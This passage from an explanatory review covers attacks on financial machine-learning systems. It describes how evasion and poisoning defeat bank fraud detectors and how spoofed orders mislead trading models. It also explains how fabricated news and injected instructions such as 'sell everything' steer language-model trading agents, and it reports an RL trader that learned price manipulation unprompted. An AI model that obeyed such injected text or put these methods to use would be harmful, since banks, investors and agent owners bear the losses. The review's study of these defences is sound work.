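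The program reads the visible fields, chooses values for the fields it controls and submits the payment. It earns one point if the bank accepts the payment and nothing if the bank blocks it. After each result, it adjusts the range from which it draws its next values. It doesn't need a copy of the model or any earlier payments to study. Every attempt is also a real fraud, so the program has to balance trying new values against repeating those that already work.

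Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on simulated card payments, against a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table shows the cumulative share of frauds accepted after 300 and 4,000 attempts.

| What the attacker cannot see or set | Random forest, 300 attempts | Random forest, 4,000 attempts | Neural network, 300 attempts | Neural network, 4,000 attempts |
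|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 75% | 72% | 89% |
| Customer totals | 32% | 74% | 79% | 92% |
| Terminal totals | 12% | 53% | 64% | 91% |
| Both kinds of total | 24% | 28% | 80% | 97% |

These averages include the early failures, so they understate how well the attack works once it has learned. Against the random forest with nothing hidden, the attack succeeded in 37% of the first 1,000 attempts and 75% of all 4,000, which means about 88% of the last 3,000 succeeded.

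Hiding both kinds of total protected the random forest well. The attack succeeded only 28% of the time, compared with the 18% of ordinary frauds that the forest missed in the researchers' test. In 4,000 attempts, a thief would have failed about 2,880 times, possibly getting a card blocked each time.

The neural network caught ordinary frauds just as well, but the same restriction did not protect it at all. The attack failed only about 120 times in 4,000 attempts, with 60 of those failures in the first 300. The few fields under the thief's control evidently outweighed the totals in the network's scoring.

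The experiment makes some things easier for the thief than they would be in practice. The program gets an immediate and reliable answer after every payment, all the fields are numbers, and nothing limits how fast it can try again. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is no immediate threat to any real system.

In another respect, the test may understate the thief's chances. The researchers trained the detectors on data with equal numbers of frauds and honest payments. The random forest's results on such data imply a false-alarm rate of about 4.3%. At that rate, a bank with 999,000 honest payments would stop about 43,000 of them. It would probably have to raise its threshold for stopping payments, which would let more frauds through.

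Delayed feedback would matter less to a thief with enough cards to use each one only once. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues asked how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. The 2025 results suggest that the number depends heavily on which model the bank uses.

### Attacks on an Italian bank's transfers

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano gave the attacker a different advantage, knowledge of the victim. The attacker built a copy of the bank's detector, tested each planned fraud on the copy and submitted only the ones that passed. Between 60% and 100% of the submitted frauds evaded the real detector, depending on the type of model. Knowing more about the bank's system made little difference unless the attacker knew everything.

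Paladini and colleagues extended this into a poisoning attack. They used records of real transfers from an Italian bank and added frauds, most of them synthetic. In their simulation, the attacker has put malware on 30 customers' devices, so the attacker can see their past transfers and make new ones in their names. From this history, the attacker can compute the totals that would be hidden from an ordinary card thief.

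The attacker studies how much and when each victim usually spends, then plans a transfer that fits the pattern and tests it on the copy. If the copy flags the transfer, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again. The transfers that pass go to the bank. If the bank's model catches one, the bank protects that customer from further theft. If the model passes it, the transfer enters the training data as an honest payment. The bank retrains every one or two weeks, and the attacker then tries larger amounts. The simulation covers two months.

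The defence is a form of adversarial training suited to transfers. The bank takes real honest transfers and keeps their amounts and times, which an attacker can imitate. It changes details such as the recipient and the internet address, which an attacker cannot easily match, and then recomputes the totals. If the current model classifies one of these made-up frauds as honest, the bank adds it to the training data, labelled as fraud.

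The table shows the average amount stolen from the 30 victims over three simulations. In each simulation, the attacker raised the amounts quickly and the bank retrained its model every two weeks.

| Bank's model | Attacker knows nothing about it, no defence | Same attacker, with defence | Attacker knows everything, no defence | Same attacker, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
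| Random forest plus anomaly detector | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |

The random forest limited the losses better than the neural network, as it did against FRAUD-RLA. The support vector machine, which here separates frauds from honest payments with a single straight boundary, did worst. Without the defence, it protected only 57% of the victims from the attacker who knew nothing about it, while the random forest protected 91%.

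Differences between individual results may be due to chance, because the researchers picked the 30 victims at random. For example, an attacker who knew which fields XGBoost used and when the bank retrained it stole €190,480, less than the one who knew nothing, even though more knowledge should not make an attacker worse at stealing.

The defence worked best on XGBoost and did little for the forest with an anomaly detector, a second model that looks for unusual payments. Against a more cautious attacker, losses with that combination rose by 31.89%, from €46,622 to €61,491. The paper's introduction wrongly lists this figure as a reduction. The defence also raised false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model, which would give the bank with 4,995 false alarms between about 5,660 and 9,130.

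Two other defences brought no consistent benefit. Training the neural network on records altered with FGSM did not help because the attacker's transfers did not resemble those records, and looking for unusual transfers did not help because the attacker had designed the fraudulent ones to look normal. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tackles the mismatch between the altered records and the attacker's transfers by working out how a change to a raw payment would alter the computed fields.

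### How much of the theft was due to poisoning

It is hard to tell how much the false labels contributed to these losses. The poisoning rates that Paladini and colleagues report imply that, when the attacker had limited knowledge, only about 55 to 115 frauds entered the training data among some 476,000 transfers. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues doubted that even a large group of fraudsters could add enough payments to affect a bank's model. But they pointed out that retraining can give recent payments more influence, which would make poisoning easier.

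A fraudulent transfer that the bank accepts can help the attacker even if the bank never retrains its model. The transfer becomes part of the victim's history and raises the average against which the bank judges the next one. If a customer has made ten transfers averaging €200 and the bank accepts a fraudulent one of €1,000, the average rises to €273, and the next large transfer looks a little less unusual.

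The four experiments do not include a bank that never retrains, so they cannot separate this effect from the effect of the false labels. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference to the attack's overall success, except that it nearly doubled the neural network's losses when the attacker knew everything. The results are strong evidence that an attacker with access to customers' accounts could steal a lot of money by gradually increasing the amounts, but weaker evidence that the attacker would do so by changing what the model learns.

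The attack also needs more preparation than ordinary card fraud, because the attacker has to infect each victim's device and obtain real bank transfers to train the copy. In the simulation, those transfers came from the same bank, which probably made the copy more accurate. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that banks do not publish such data, and Lunghi and colleagues argue that the need to infect devices limits how many attacks criminals could carry out.

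The researchers also found that their defence was better at stopping the first fraud against a customer than later ones. After a customer's first payment to a new recipient, a bank could add a simple check, such as a phone call, before counting that payment towards the customer's normal behaviour.

### Whether criminals probe live models

Researchers ran all these attacks in laboratories, except for Cartella's test, which they ran on a production system. Criminals could do something similar. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues described how a fraudster with many stolen cards might make a series of payments to learn what a bank accepts, losing some cards along the way, but they did not report an actual case.

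The closest known practice to probing a fraud model is card testing, in which criminals make small payments with stolen card numbers to find out which cards still work. This gives them many accepted and declined payments to learn from, but they are usually testing the card rather than the model. A decline reveals little about where the fraud threshold lies, because the card may have expired, the security code may be wrong or the account may be empty. A successful £1 payment is also weak evidence that a £400 payment would pass.

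Research suggests that most real fraudsters are less sophisticated than the attacker in the Milan simulation, who copies the customer's habits. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the cardholder's past behaviour does not seem to influence most fraudsters' first payment with a newly stolen card. Lunghi's doctoral thesis (2025) also finds, using a model of fraudsters' behaviour backed by experiments on real industrial data, that they know little about the cards they steal.

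This evidence comes from frauds that somebody eventually identified, so a criminal who had learned to imitate honest payments would be less likely to appear in it. Banks also rarely share fraud records, for confidentiality reasons, so outside researchers cannot easily look for signs of probing.

A bank could look in its own records for attempts to find the threshold. Someone searching for it would tend to change one thing at a time, for example by trying £200, £300 and £250 at the same shop with different cards. Each payment might look harmless on its own card, so the bank would have to compare attempts across cards, linking them by a shared device, delivery address or internet address.

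## Trading models misled by false orders and changed markets

A trader can influence a rival's model more directly than a card thief can influence a bank's, because any order sent to an exchange soon appears in the data that every trading model uses. The thief can only guess at the payment history that the bank's model uses.

### What an order book shows

An order book is an exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders. Each order gives a number of shares and either the highest price the buyer will pay or the lowest price the seller will accept. When a buyer and a seller agree on a price, they trade and their orders leave the book.

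A simple way to predict the next price move is to compare the two sides:

imbalance = (B − S) / (B + S)

B is the number of shares in buy orders and S the number in sell orders. The result runs from −1 (only sell orders) to +1 (only buy orders). A model fitted to old order books learns how often each level of imbalance came before a price rise. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) explain that traders interpret one-sided pressure in the book as a change in the balance between investors who want to buy and those who want to sell, and that this moves the price.

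Newer models read every message sent to the exchange. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that reads the last 500 orders, cancellations and trades in Google's shares and generates a likely next message. The paper's test data has 6.17 million messages a day, so 500 messages cover about two seconds.

### How false orders change the imbalance

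Suppose a trader wants to sell 100 shares and has offered them at £10.01, where a total of 300 shares are on sale, including the trader's. The trader then places two buy orders of 1,000 shares each, with no intention of buying.

| Price | Side | Shares before | Shares after the false orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.03 | Sell | 400 | 400 |
| £10.02 | Sell | 300 | 300 |
| £10.01 | Sell | 300 | 300 |
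| £9.99 | Buy | 300 | 300 |
| £9.98 | Buy | 300 | 1,300 |
| £9.97 | Buy | 400 | 1,400 |

The imbalance rises from 0 to 2,000/4,000, or 0.5. A model that has learned to predict a price rise at 0.5 buys the trader's shares at £10.01. The trader then cancels the false orders, having made 2p a share more than by selling immediately at £9.99. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned this practice, known as spoofing, in the United States.

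Spoofing is an evasion attack when it targets a model. The altered order book is still valid data, unlike a loan application with a false income, because the false orders really are in the book and anyone could trade against them.

That is also the spoofer's main risk. If someone suddenly sold 1,600 shares, the spoofer would have to buy 1,000 unwanted shares at £9.98. A further 5p fall would cost the spoofer £50, compared with the £2 gained on the genuine sale. Spoofers therefore tend to avoid the best price, where orders fill first. A model that compared only the 300 shares on each side at the best prices would detect no change in this book.

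### The 2020 experiment with Nasdaq orders

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a computer could design false orders to fool a machine-learning model. They used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, taking only the first hour of each day. For each share, they trained models on 16 days of data and tested them on four.

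The models took as input an average of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighted by the number of shares at each, rather than the imbalance. In the small book above, the same kind of average falls from £10.00 to £9.9875 when the false buy orders arrive, because they add weight to the lower prices. The false orders therefore lower this signal while making the imbalance look like buying pressure, so an attacker needs to know which signal the target uses.

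Each model took one minute of these averages, 6,000 values, as input and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds. Goldblum and colleagues compared a linear model, an ordinary neural network and an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Random guessing is right 33.3% of the time, and the models were right between 34.2% and 37.1% of the time. This advantage is small, but the researchers note that profitable models typically beat simple guesses by only a few percentage points.

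The attacker could add orders for whole shares at any of the ten best buy or sell prices, worth at most $100,000 in total. The simulation kept each order in the book until the next trade at its price, then counted it as filled. For comparison, the researchers placed random orders worth more than $2 million. The table shows how often each model was right.

| Share | Model | No attack | Random orders | Designed orders |
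|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% |
| Ford | Neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% |
| General Electric | Neural network | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% |
| Nvidia | Neural network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% |
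| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% |

The designed orders did far more damage than the random ones, using at most a twentieth of the money. They made 80% of the neural network's correct predictions for Ford wrong, though they were only about 0.4% of the shares in the order book. The attacker lost less than $1 on average, before fees, because few of the orders filled and prices rose about as often as they fell.

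Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, so $100,000 paid for orders of about 550 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. Each added share therefore changed the average more, and the attack could not adjust it finely enough.

Goldblum and colleagues call this first attack entirely unrealistic as a threat. The attacker knew the model's weights and the correct answer, and could see the whole minute of trading before choosing the first order.

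### Orders prepared in advance

The second attack removed these advantages. The researchers used old data to design one fixed sequence of orders, then replayed it in minutes of trading that the attacker had not seen. They also tested it on models other than the one they had designed it on. They counted how often a correct prediction for Ford changed to the one the attacker wanted.

A sequence designed on the neural network fooled that network in 36% of cases, the linear model in 12% and the LSTM in 40%. A sequence designed on the linear model fooled that model in 10% of cases, the neural network in 24% and the LSTM in 31%. The LSTM had resisted the direct attack fairly well, probably because its gradients were a poor guide for designing the attack. A firm that ran only the direct test would have overestimated the LSTM's safety.

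The successful sequences were easy to interpret. The attacker made a model predict a fall by placing sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Some attacks also concentrated orders far from the best prices, as human spoofers do, although nobody had programmed the computer to imitate them.

These results fall far short of demonstrating a profitable attack. One test covered only 341 correct predictions, so its margin of error is about five percentage points. All the models for a given share learned from the same data. The simulation replayed the rest of the market as it had happened, so no other trader responded to the false orders. The reported results are for predictions rather than trading profits.

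In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) object that the attack works only on thinly traded shares, because a busy order book can change completely before the attacker's orders arrive. The Nvidia result suggests the opposite, since models were hardest to fool on the share with the least trading. But that result came from a replay without delays, which cannot test their objection, and both obstacles may exist in a live market.

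Nehemya and colleagues attacked the data feed instead. Their attacker is either the broker or someone who intercepts the prices a broker sends to a trading program. They used three days of prices to prepare one small alteration, which fooled three kinds of model on later data. A firm could detect the altered prices by comparing two feeds. Comparing feeds would not catch spoofing, because the false orders are in the real order book and appear in every accurate feed.

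### What research from 2025 and 2026 adds

Researchers still know little about practical attacks on trading models. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) describes research on attacks against financial time series as early-stage. *When AI Meets Wall Street* lists transfer between models and real-time behaviour among the open questions.

The closest support for the 2020 result comes from Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to predict bitcoin's price over the next second on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, then added hypothetical orders to its input. Large buy orders near the best price raised the forecast and large sell orders lowered it. Orders of at least $50,000 had the strongest effects. The exact effects are uncertain because they were averaged over only ten moments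 for each combination of order size and distance from the best price.

Fabre and Challet also used the network to look for possible spoofing among 88 million real orders. For each order, they calculated whether it would help someone trying to sell or buy $100 of bitcoin on the other side of the book. About 31% of orders worth $4,500 or more passed this test. These orders were not necessarily spoofing, because the data did not identify the traders, the test did not require them to cancel the orders, and an honest trader may have good reasons to place a large order away from the best price. In the second after these orders, prices moved an average of only 0.0015% in the expected direction, compared with 0.0005% after other large orders.

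In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that generate whole streams of orders. They inserted a series of 100 purchases or sales into the simulated market and measured how the price responded. All 25 combinations of five models and five shares showed a measurable effect. In real markets, a series four times as large moves the price about twice as far, but the models' estimates ranged from 2.4 to 5.4 times as far. Real prices also move partly back after the trading stops, which the models failed to reproduce. The test shows that the models react to other people's trading, but it used completed trades, which cost money, so it doesn't show that cancelled orders would fool them.

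A trading program can also learn to manipulate prices itself. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) rewarded a program for profit in a simulated market where small trades had a disproportionately large effect on the price. Ten purchases of one share raised the price about eight times as much as a single sale of ten shares lowered it. Without being told to manipulate the price, the program learned to exploit this using real trades rather than false orders. It bought and sold in different-sized steps, ending with no shares and a profit. This worked at moderate volatility, but no method could find the opportunity when volatility was high.

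### JPMorgan's spoofing settlement

Spoofing has worked in live markets. The CFTC (2020), the American regulator of futures markets, found that between 2008 and 2016 JPMorgan traders placed hundreds of thousands of orders for precious metals and US Treasury futures that they intended to cancel. In September 2020, the bank agreed to pay $920.2 million over these orders. The total consisted of a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million in compensation and $172.0 million in surrendered gains.

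The bank also settled related criminal charges. The authorities credited payments under one agreement against the other, so the amounts of about $920 million in the two announcements are largely the same money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a court dismissed the criminal case in March 2024 after the bank met its obligations.

The CFTC found that the traders meant to "deceive market participants into executing against other orders they wanted filled". In *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million*, the U.S. Department of Justice describes a scheme to defraud "other market participants". Neither announcement specifies whether those participants were people, fixed-rule programs or machine-learning models.

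The case is therefore strong evidence that false orders can mislead a market, but weaker evidence that they can mislead machine-learning models, which some of the victims may have used. To prove that a false order misled a particular model, investigators would need the model's forecasts from just before and just after the order, and evidence that the changed forecast led to a trade.

### When the market changes without an attacker

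A market panic can mislead the same models without any false orders. Suppose a model buys when the imbalance is high. In calm trading, it is right 60% of the time and the price moves by 1p, so it earns an average of 0.2p a share. In a panic, sellers keep trading against the waiting buy orders, and the price rises after the same imbalance only 45% of the time, a change known as concept drift. If prices now move by 5p, the model loses an average of 0.5p a share.

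The order book may also become thinner, which is data drift. In the small book with 1,000 genuine shares on each side, one false buy order of 500 shares raises the imbalance from 0 to 0.2. With only 200 on each side, the same order raises it to 0.56. A panic can therefore make spoofing easier, although it also increases the risk that the false order will fill.

Quant Strats' *Retraining ML models post-pandemic* quotes Amanda West of Refinitiv, a financial data company, who held that the market turmoil of March 2020 forced firms to revisit their models and that many institutions would have had to revise a large portion of them. This is a data supplier's judgement, and it does not show how much accuracy the models lost or how much money their owners lost.

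More recent tests of order-book models give little evidence of how they would perform in a crash. Bismuth and colleagues tested theirs on January and February 2026, when Google's daily volatility averaged 1.70%, compared with 1.44% in the training years. They describe this as no dramatic change in conditions. The training period included a more volatile quarter, the second of 2025, at 1.80%. Even within the test, the original model's errors grew 3.1-fold over 500 generated messages, because each mistake fed into the next prediction. Further training reduced the growth to 2.3-fold.

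Using a model on a different stock can also cause distribution shift. *Painting the market* (2025) compares two models that generate order books, one trained on Google stock data and the other on Intel. The Intel model performed poorly even on Intel data, with too little variety in its output, but it still beat the Google model there on one of the two main measures. A model that does well on one stock may therefore not be safe to use on another.

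Developers can train trading models for harsher conditions. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) trains a market maker, a program that continually offers to buy and sell, against an opponent that chooses difficult market conditions. Earlier research found that such training can make a market maker more robust when its assumptions are wrong, but it can prepare the program only for the kinds of conditions the opponent can create.

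*TraderBench* (2026) tests trading agents on past cryptocurrency prices with added noise and false signals. Unaltered prices count for 40% of the score and ordinary noise for 30%, so an agent could fail both harsher tests and still score 70%. A firm worried about a crash would need to look at the results for each test.

Trading firms can at least detect a failing model quickly. If the model in the example makes 100 independent trades, its owner expects about 60 correct predictions but sees about 45, a gap that chance would rarely produce. At 1,000 shares a trade, the model has lost about £500 by then, and an automatic limit could stop it. The owner would still have to find out why it failed. Large orders cancelled just after a trade may be a sign of spoofing, but honest traders also cancel orders when they panic.

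## Trading agents that act on fabricated news

On April 23, 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The hackers caused this brief fall without placing any orders, whereas a spoofer always risks having a false order filled.

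Some investors now use trading agents, programs in which a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) reads the news for them and decides what to buy and sell. In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. A person who saw the 2013 report could have checked another news site before trading, but an agent may trade before its owner has seen the story.

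### From a headline to an order

Wang and Saxena built an agent from about 130 lines of code and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024. For each decision, the code sends the model one long message containing the stock's price, trading volume and technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices), recent news, and the agent's shareholdings and available cash. The message also includes a strategy of following the trend and leaning towards buying when the price is above its recent averages. The model replies with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or limit a loss.

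Suppose a share costs $105 and its recent averages are $102 and $98. With ordinary news, the agent buys. If the news also includes a false report that police have arrested the company's chief executive, the averages still favor buying, but the agent may hold or sell. Unlike the invented lender's formula, the agent doesn't give each input a fixed weight, so its owner cannot work out in advance how much a story will count.

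### False instructions and false evidence

An attacker can feed a trading agent two kinds of text. The better-known kind, which security researchers call prompt injection, contains false instructions, such as to ignore the agent's strategy and sell everything. A genuine news story would not normally contain instructions to the model, so a filter can look for them.

The other kind gives the agent false evidence by reporting something that did not happen, without changing its instructions. Because the agent's strategy requires it to take account of news, it can follow all its rules and still make the trade the attacker wants.

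Both are evasion attacks, although some researchers call false news "data poisoning".

### The experiment of October 2026

Wang and Saxena compared the two kinds of text on 15 American stocks, using historical prices and about 10,000 simulated decisions. Their attacker can post on public sites that the agent reads, but does not know the agent's model or instructions. The attacker has no money to trade with and cannot take over a news agency, and so is weaker than the hackers of 2013.

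In the main test, the researchers tried 25 pieces of false evidence and 20 false instructions on every stock, ten times each. The table shows how often the agent's decision changed.

| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false fact | 79.1% |
| An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
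| Vague claims about market mood | 50.7% |
| All false evidence | 61.7% |
| All false instructions | 13.8% |

A quarter of the false instructions were meant to make the agent misuse tools it did not have. Excluding these instructions raises the rate for instructions to 16.2%, still far below the rate for evidence.

Two messages of about 30 words each, one about an arrest and one about a resignation, changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. They still worked on three stocks when the researchers surrounded the false story with up to 240 other headlines. However, those headlines came from 12 general market items, and none contradicted the story. The agent did check which company a story was about, and the attack succeeded only 7% of the time when the story named a different company from the one the agent was considering.

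Wang and Saxena also changed the wording of some stories while keeping the claim the same. Removing the apparent source or the signs of urgency from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility rather than to evidence it can verify. But they tested this story on only one stock, with five runs for each wording. The agent nearly always gives the same answer to the same message, so the five runs amount to little more than one decision. The test shows that wording can change the agent's decision, but it is too small to show how often this happens.

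### The effect of what the agent was about to do

The invented indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. Wang and Saxena argue that a false panel cannot contradict a purchase that the real indicators already support. A simpler explanation is that the panel predicted a rising price, which gave the agent no reason to cancel a purchase. False facts changed 69% of planned holds and every planned purchase.

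When the agent already owned the shares, none of the stories tested changed its decision. Wang and Saxena do not count this as resistance, because the agent had been about to sell anyway. More cautious instructions reduced the attacks' average success rate from 70% to 28%. With those instructions, no attack worked on three stocks that the agent had been about to hold, but 70% still worked on two that it had been about to buy.

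### Unlabelled stories and larger models

In most of these tests, the false story came at the end of the news under a label marking it as adversarial. Wang and Saxena also tried placing it first, as an ordinary headline with no label. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 46% of its decisions in this version, compared with none when the story came last with a label. The share of changed decisions rose from 34% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini and from 67% to 72% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and stayed at 70% for GPT-4.1-mini.

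A safety test that labels its attacks can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. The researchers changed the label and the story's position together, so their experiment does not show which mattered more. They also used the 12 stories that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so an ordinary false story would probably succeed less often.

Larger models gave only partial protection. The next table shows success rates for five of the strongest messages on five stocks, with the label in place.

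| Model | False facts | Market mood | Indicator panel | Several sources | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o could compare the invented panel with the real indicators in the same message, but nothing in it contradicted an arrest. GPT-5 did better on false facts and worse on the panel. Every kind of attack except false facts had only one message, so a single stock changes the result by 20 percentage points. None of these models is among the strongest available in December 2026.

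### Dividing the work among several agents

Some systems divide the decision among several agents. *TradingAgents* (2024) copies the structure of a trading firm, with seven roles that include a news analyst, a trader and a risk manager. A false story then has to get past more than one agent before it leads to a trade.

Wang and Saxena tested three such arrangements on eight stocks. Attacks succeeded least often, 9% of the time, when three analysts reported to an aggregator that combined their views for a trader. They succeeded 28% of the time against a chain of a news analyst, a risk evaluator and a trader. When the analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided, the rate was 74%, almost the same as the 75% for a single agent. The debate could make one false story look like agreement among three analysts.

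The 9% is hard to interpret because the researchers did not test whether the same arrangement would act on true breaking news, and an arrangement that ignored all surprising news would score 0%.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found that the best arrangement of agents depends on whether the attacker wants to trigger selling or buying. They tested four American stocks and Bitcoin over the first three months of 2026, replacing a tenth of the news articles with fabricated ones. With GPT-4.1 models, a single agent that combined three analysts' reports switched to selling in 5.6% of cases and to buying in 23.6%. When the analysts voted instead, the rates were 0.7% and 44.2%. The vote was weak against false good news because at least one analyst already favored buying on 44.6% of the days that counted, so deceiving one more was enough to make a majority.

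Na and colleagues tested a fuller system, with separate analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, and found that false evidence worked no better than hidden instructions. Fabricated articles succeeded 19% to 22% of the time, and instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded 24% to 30% of the time. The comparison is not exact because the two attacks entered through different analysts, but it suggests that the large gap Wang and Saxena found between false evidence and instructions may not hold for other agents.

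### What counts as a success

Wang and Saxena count an attack as successful if it changes the action or the number of shares, even if the new decision is not the one the attacker wanted. Only 4.9% of successes changed the number of shares but not the action. Even if all of those came from false evidence, leaving them out would lower the success rate of false evidence only from 62% to about 58%.

Counting only attempts that produce the action the attacker wanted has a slightly larger effect. In a separate test of 22 false events, 543 of 990 attempts (55%) changed the agent's action, and 474 (48%) produced the one the attacker wanted. Na and colleagues use this stricter definition, which explains a little of the difference between the two studies' results.

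Some of the changed decisions may not have led to a trade. The agent owned no shares in the main test, and its instructions describe selling as a way to close a position. Unless the account allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), a change from "hold" to "sell" would count as a successful attack but produce no trade.

To check how often decisions changed without false news, Wang and Saxena repeated each stock's original message ten times. None of the 150 decisions changed, so random variation does not explain the 62%. But they did not add true or harmless news about the same company, and they acknowledge that their result therefore describes the effect of the whole added block of text. The low rate for false instructions suggests that extra text alone has a limited effect.

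A test with true news would also show whether the agent responds differently to fabricated stories. Many investors would want it to change its decision if a chief executive really had been arrested. A 62% success rate for fabricated stories would suggest that the agent discounts some of them if true stories changed 95% of decisions, but not if true stories changed only 60%.

The number of decisions also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 3,750 tests of false evidence repeated 375 combinations of message and stock ten times each, all on the same trading day. For the two messages that worked on every stock, Wang and Saxena treat the 15 stocks as the sample size, so the true success rate could be as low as 78%.

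False news can change an agent's trades without losing it money. The researchers gave the agent $10,000 and let it borrow up to another $10,000, and a false story typically led it to trade about $16,000 of shares. On average, the account gained $30 after a single false good-news story and $125 after a bad one. Repeated false good news over two months left accounts an average of $1,309 better off, mostly because one stock rose, while repeated false bad news cost them an average of $309. The attacker controlled the agent's trades but not later price changes, and would need their own money to profit from the trades.

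### How other attacks compare

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, tested a trading agent against an automated attacker that learned which false stories had worked before. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023, fake items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved, and the attack changed 16 of its 60 decisions (26.67%). The attacker could also alter the agent's instructions to make it overconfident or loss-averse, which someone who can only post publicly could not do. Without changing the instructions, the attacker changed 14 decisions.

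The agent's return fell only from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three other methods of generating false news changed fewer decisions but raised the return to between 40% and 53%. With so few trades, luck affected the return more than the attack did.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave an agent $5,000 to trade about 100 stocks for one month, with no fees. It earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when the researchers added fake news. Its profit was about $317 lower with the fake news than with real news.

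A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% when given fake news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal result, but elsewhere they report that it earned 0.91% without an attack. The fake news may have helped it, or the two runs may not be comparable. In another test, the same agent lost 61% of its money because the researchers falsified its record of the shares it owned. That attack requires access to the agent's software.

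In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered real headlines in ways a human reader would not notice. One method replaced letters in a company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet, so the software could not match the headline to a stock. The other added hidden text that made the news seem bad. Their trading system combined a price forecast with a language model's judgement of the headlines and returned 19.22% over 14 months.

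Rizvani and colleagues altered the headlines for one stock on one day, then repeated this for every stock and day. The lookalike letters reduced the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points and the hidden text by 3.18 points. In the worst case, the return fell by 17.7 points, but some alterations raised it. The lookalike letters only make a headline disappear from a stock's news, so an ordinary fault that drops a headline could reduce the return by as much. Using OpenAI's o3 model to read the headlines cut the average change to 0.5 points, but the system then earned only 16.8% without an attack.

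| Study | What the attacker changes | Decisions changed | Average effect on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Adds one public post | 62% | Gain of $30 or $125 on $10,000 |
| Na and colleagues | Replaces a tenth of the articles | 19–22% | Gain of $4 on $100,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Adds fake news and alters the agent's instructions | 27% | Return down 1.2 points |
| Yan and colleagues | Adds fake news and social posts | Not reported | Return down 6.3 points |
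| Rizvani and colleagues | Alters one day's headlines for one stock | Every day tested with lookalike letters | Return down 3.2 or 3.7 points |

The dollar figures are for a single attempt, and longer campaigns can do more harm. When Na and colleagues used fabricated articles to push their agents towards buying throughout the three months, returns fell by 3.2 to 12.0 points, depending on how the agents worked together.

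### Whether banks let such agents trade

None of these studies identifies a bank that lets a language-model agent trade by itself. The services from Robinhood and the other brokers are for individual investors, who bear the losses. Few of the British financial firms surveyed in 2026 expected to let AI agents execute trades.

Professional investors may use language models in a more limited way. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people in financial technology, 20 of whom worked in asset management or at hedge funds. Nineteen said that using AI to judge news or guide trades based on it was at least somewhat common in their industry. The sample was small, and the researchers chose whom to invite. The question also covered systems that only give a person a score to consider. The researchers say there is little real-world evidence of automated trading with language models.

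Agents that manage cryptocurrency have already lost money in live use. Na and colleagues cite a case from March 2025 in which fraudulent instructions reportedly led an agent to send 55.5 ether to an attacker. In another case, an agent accidentally sent someone $442,000. Neither loss resulted from fabricated news.

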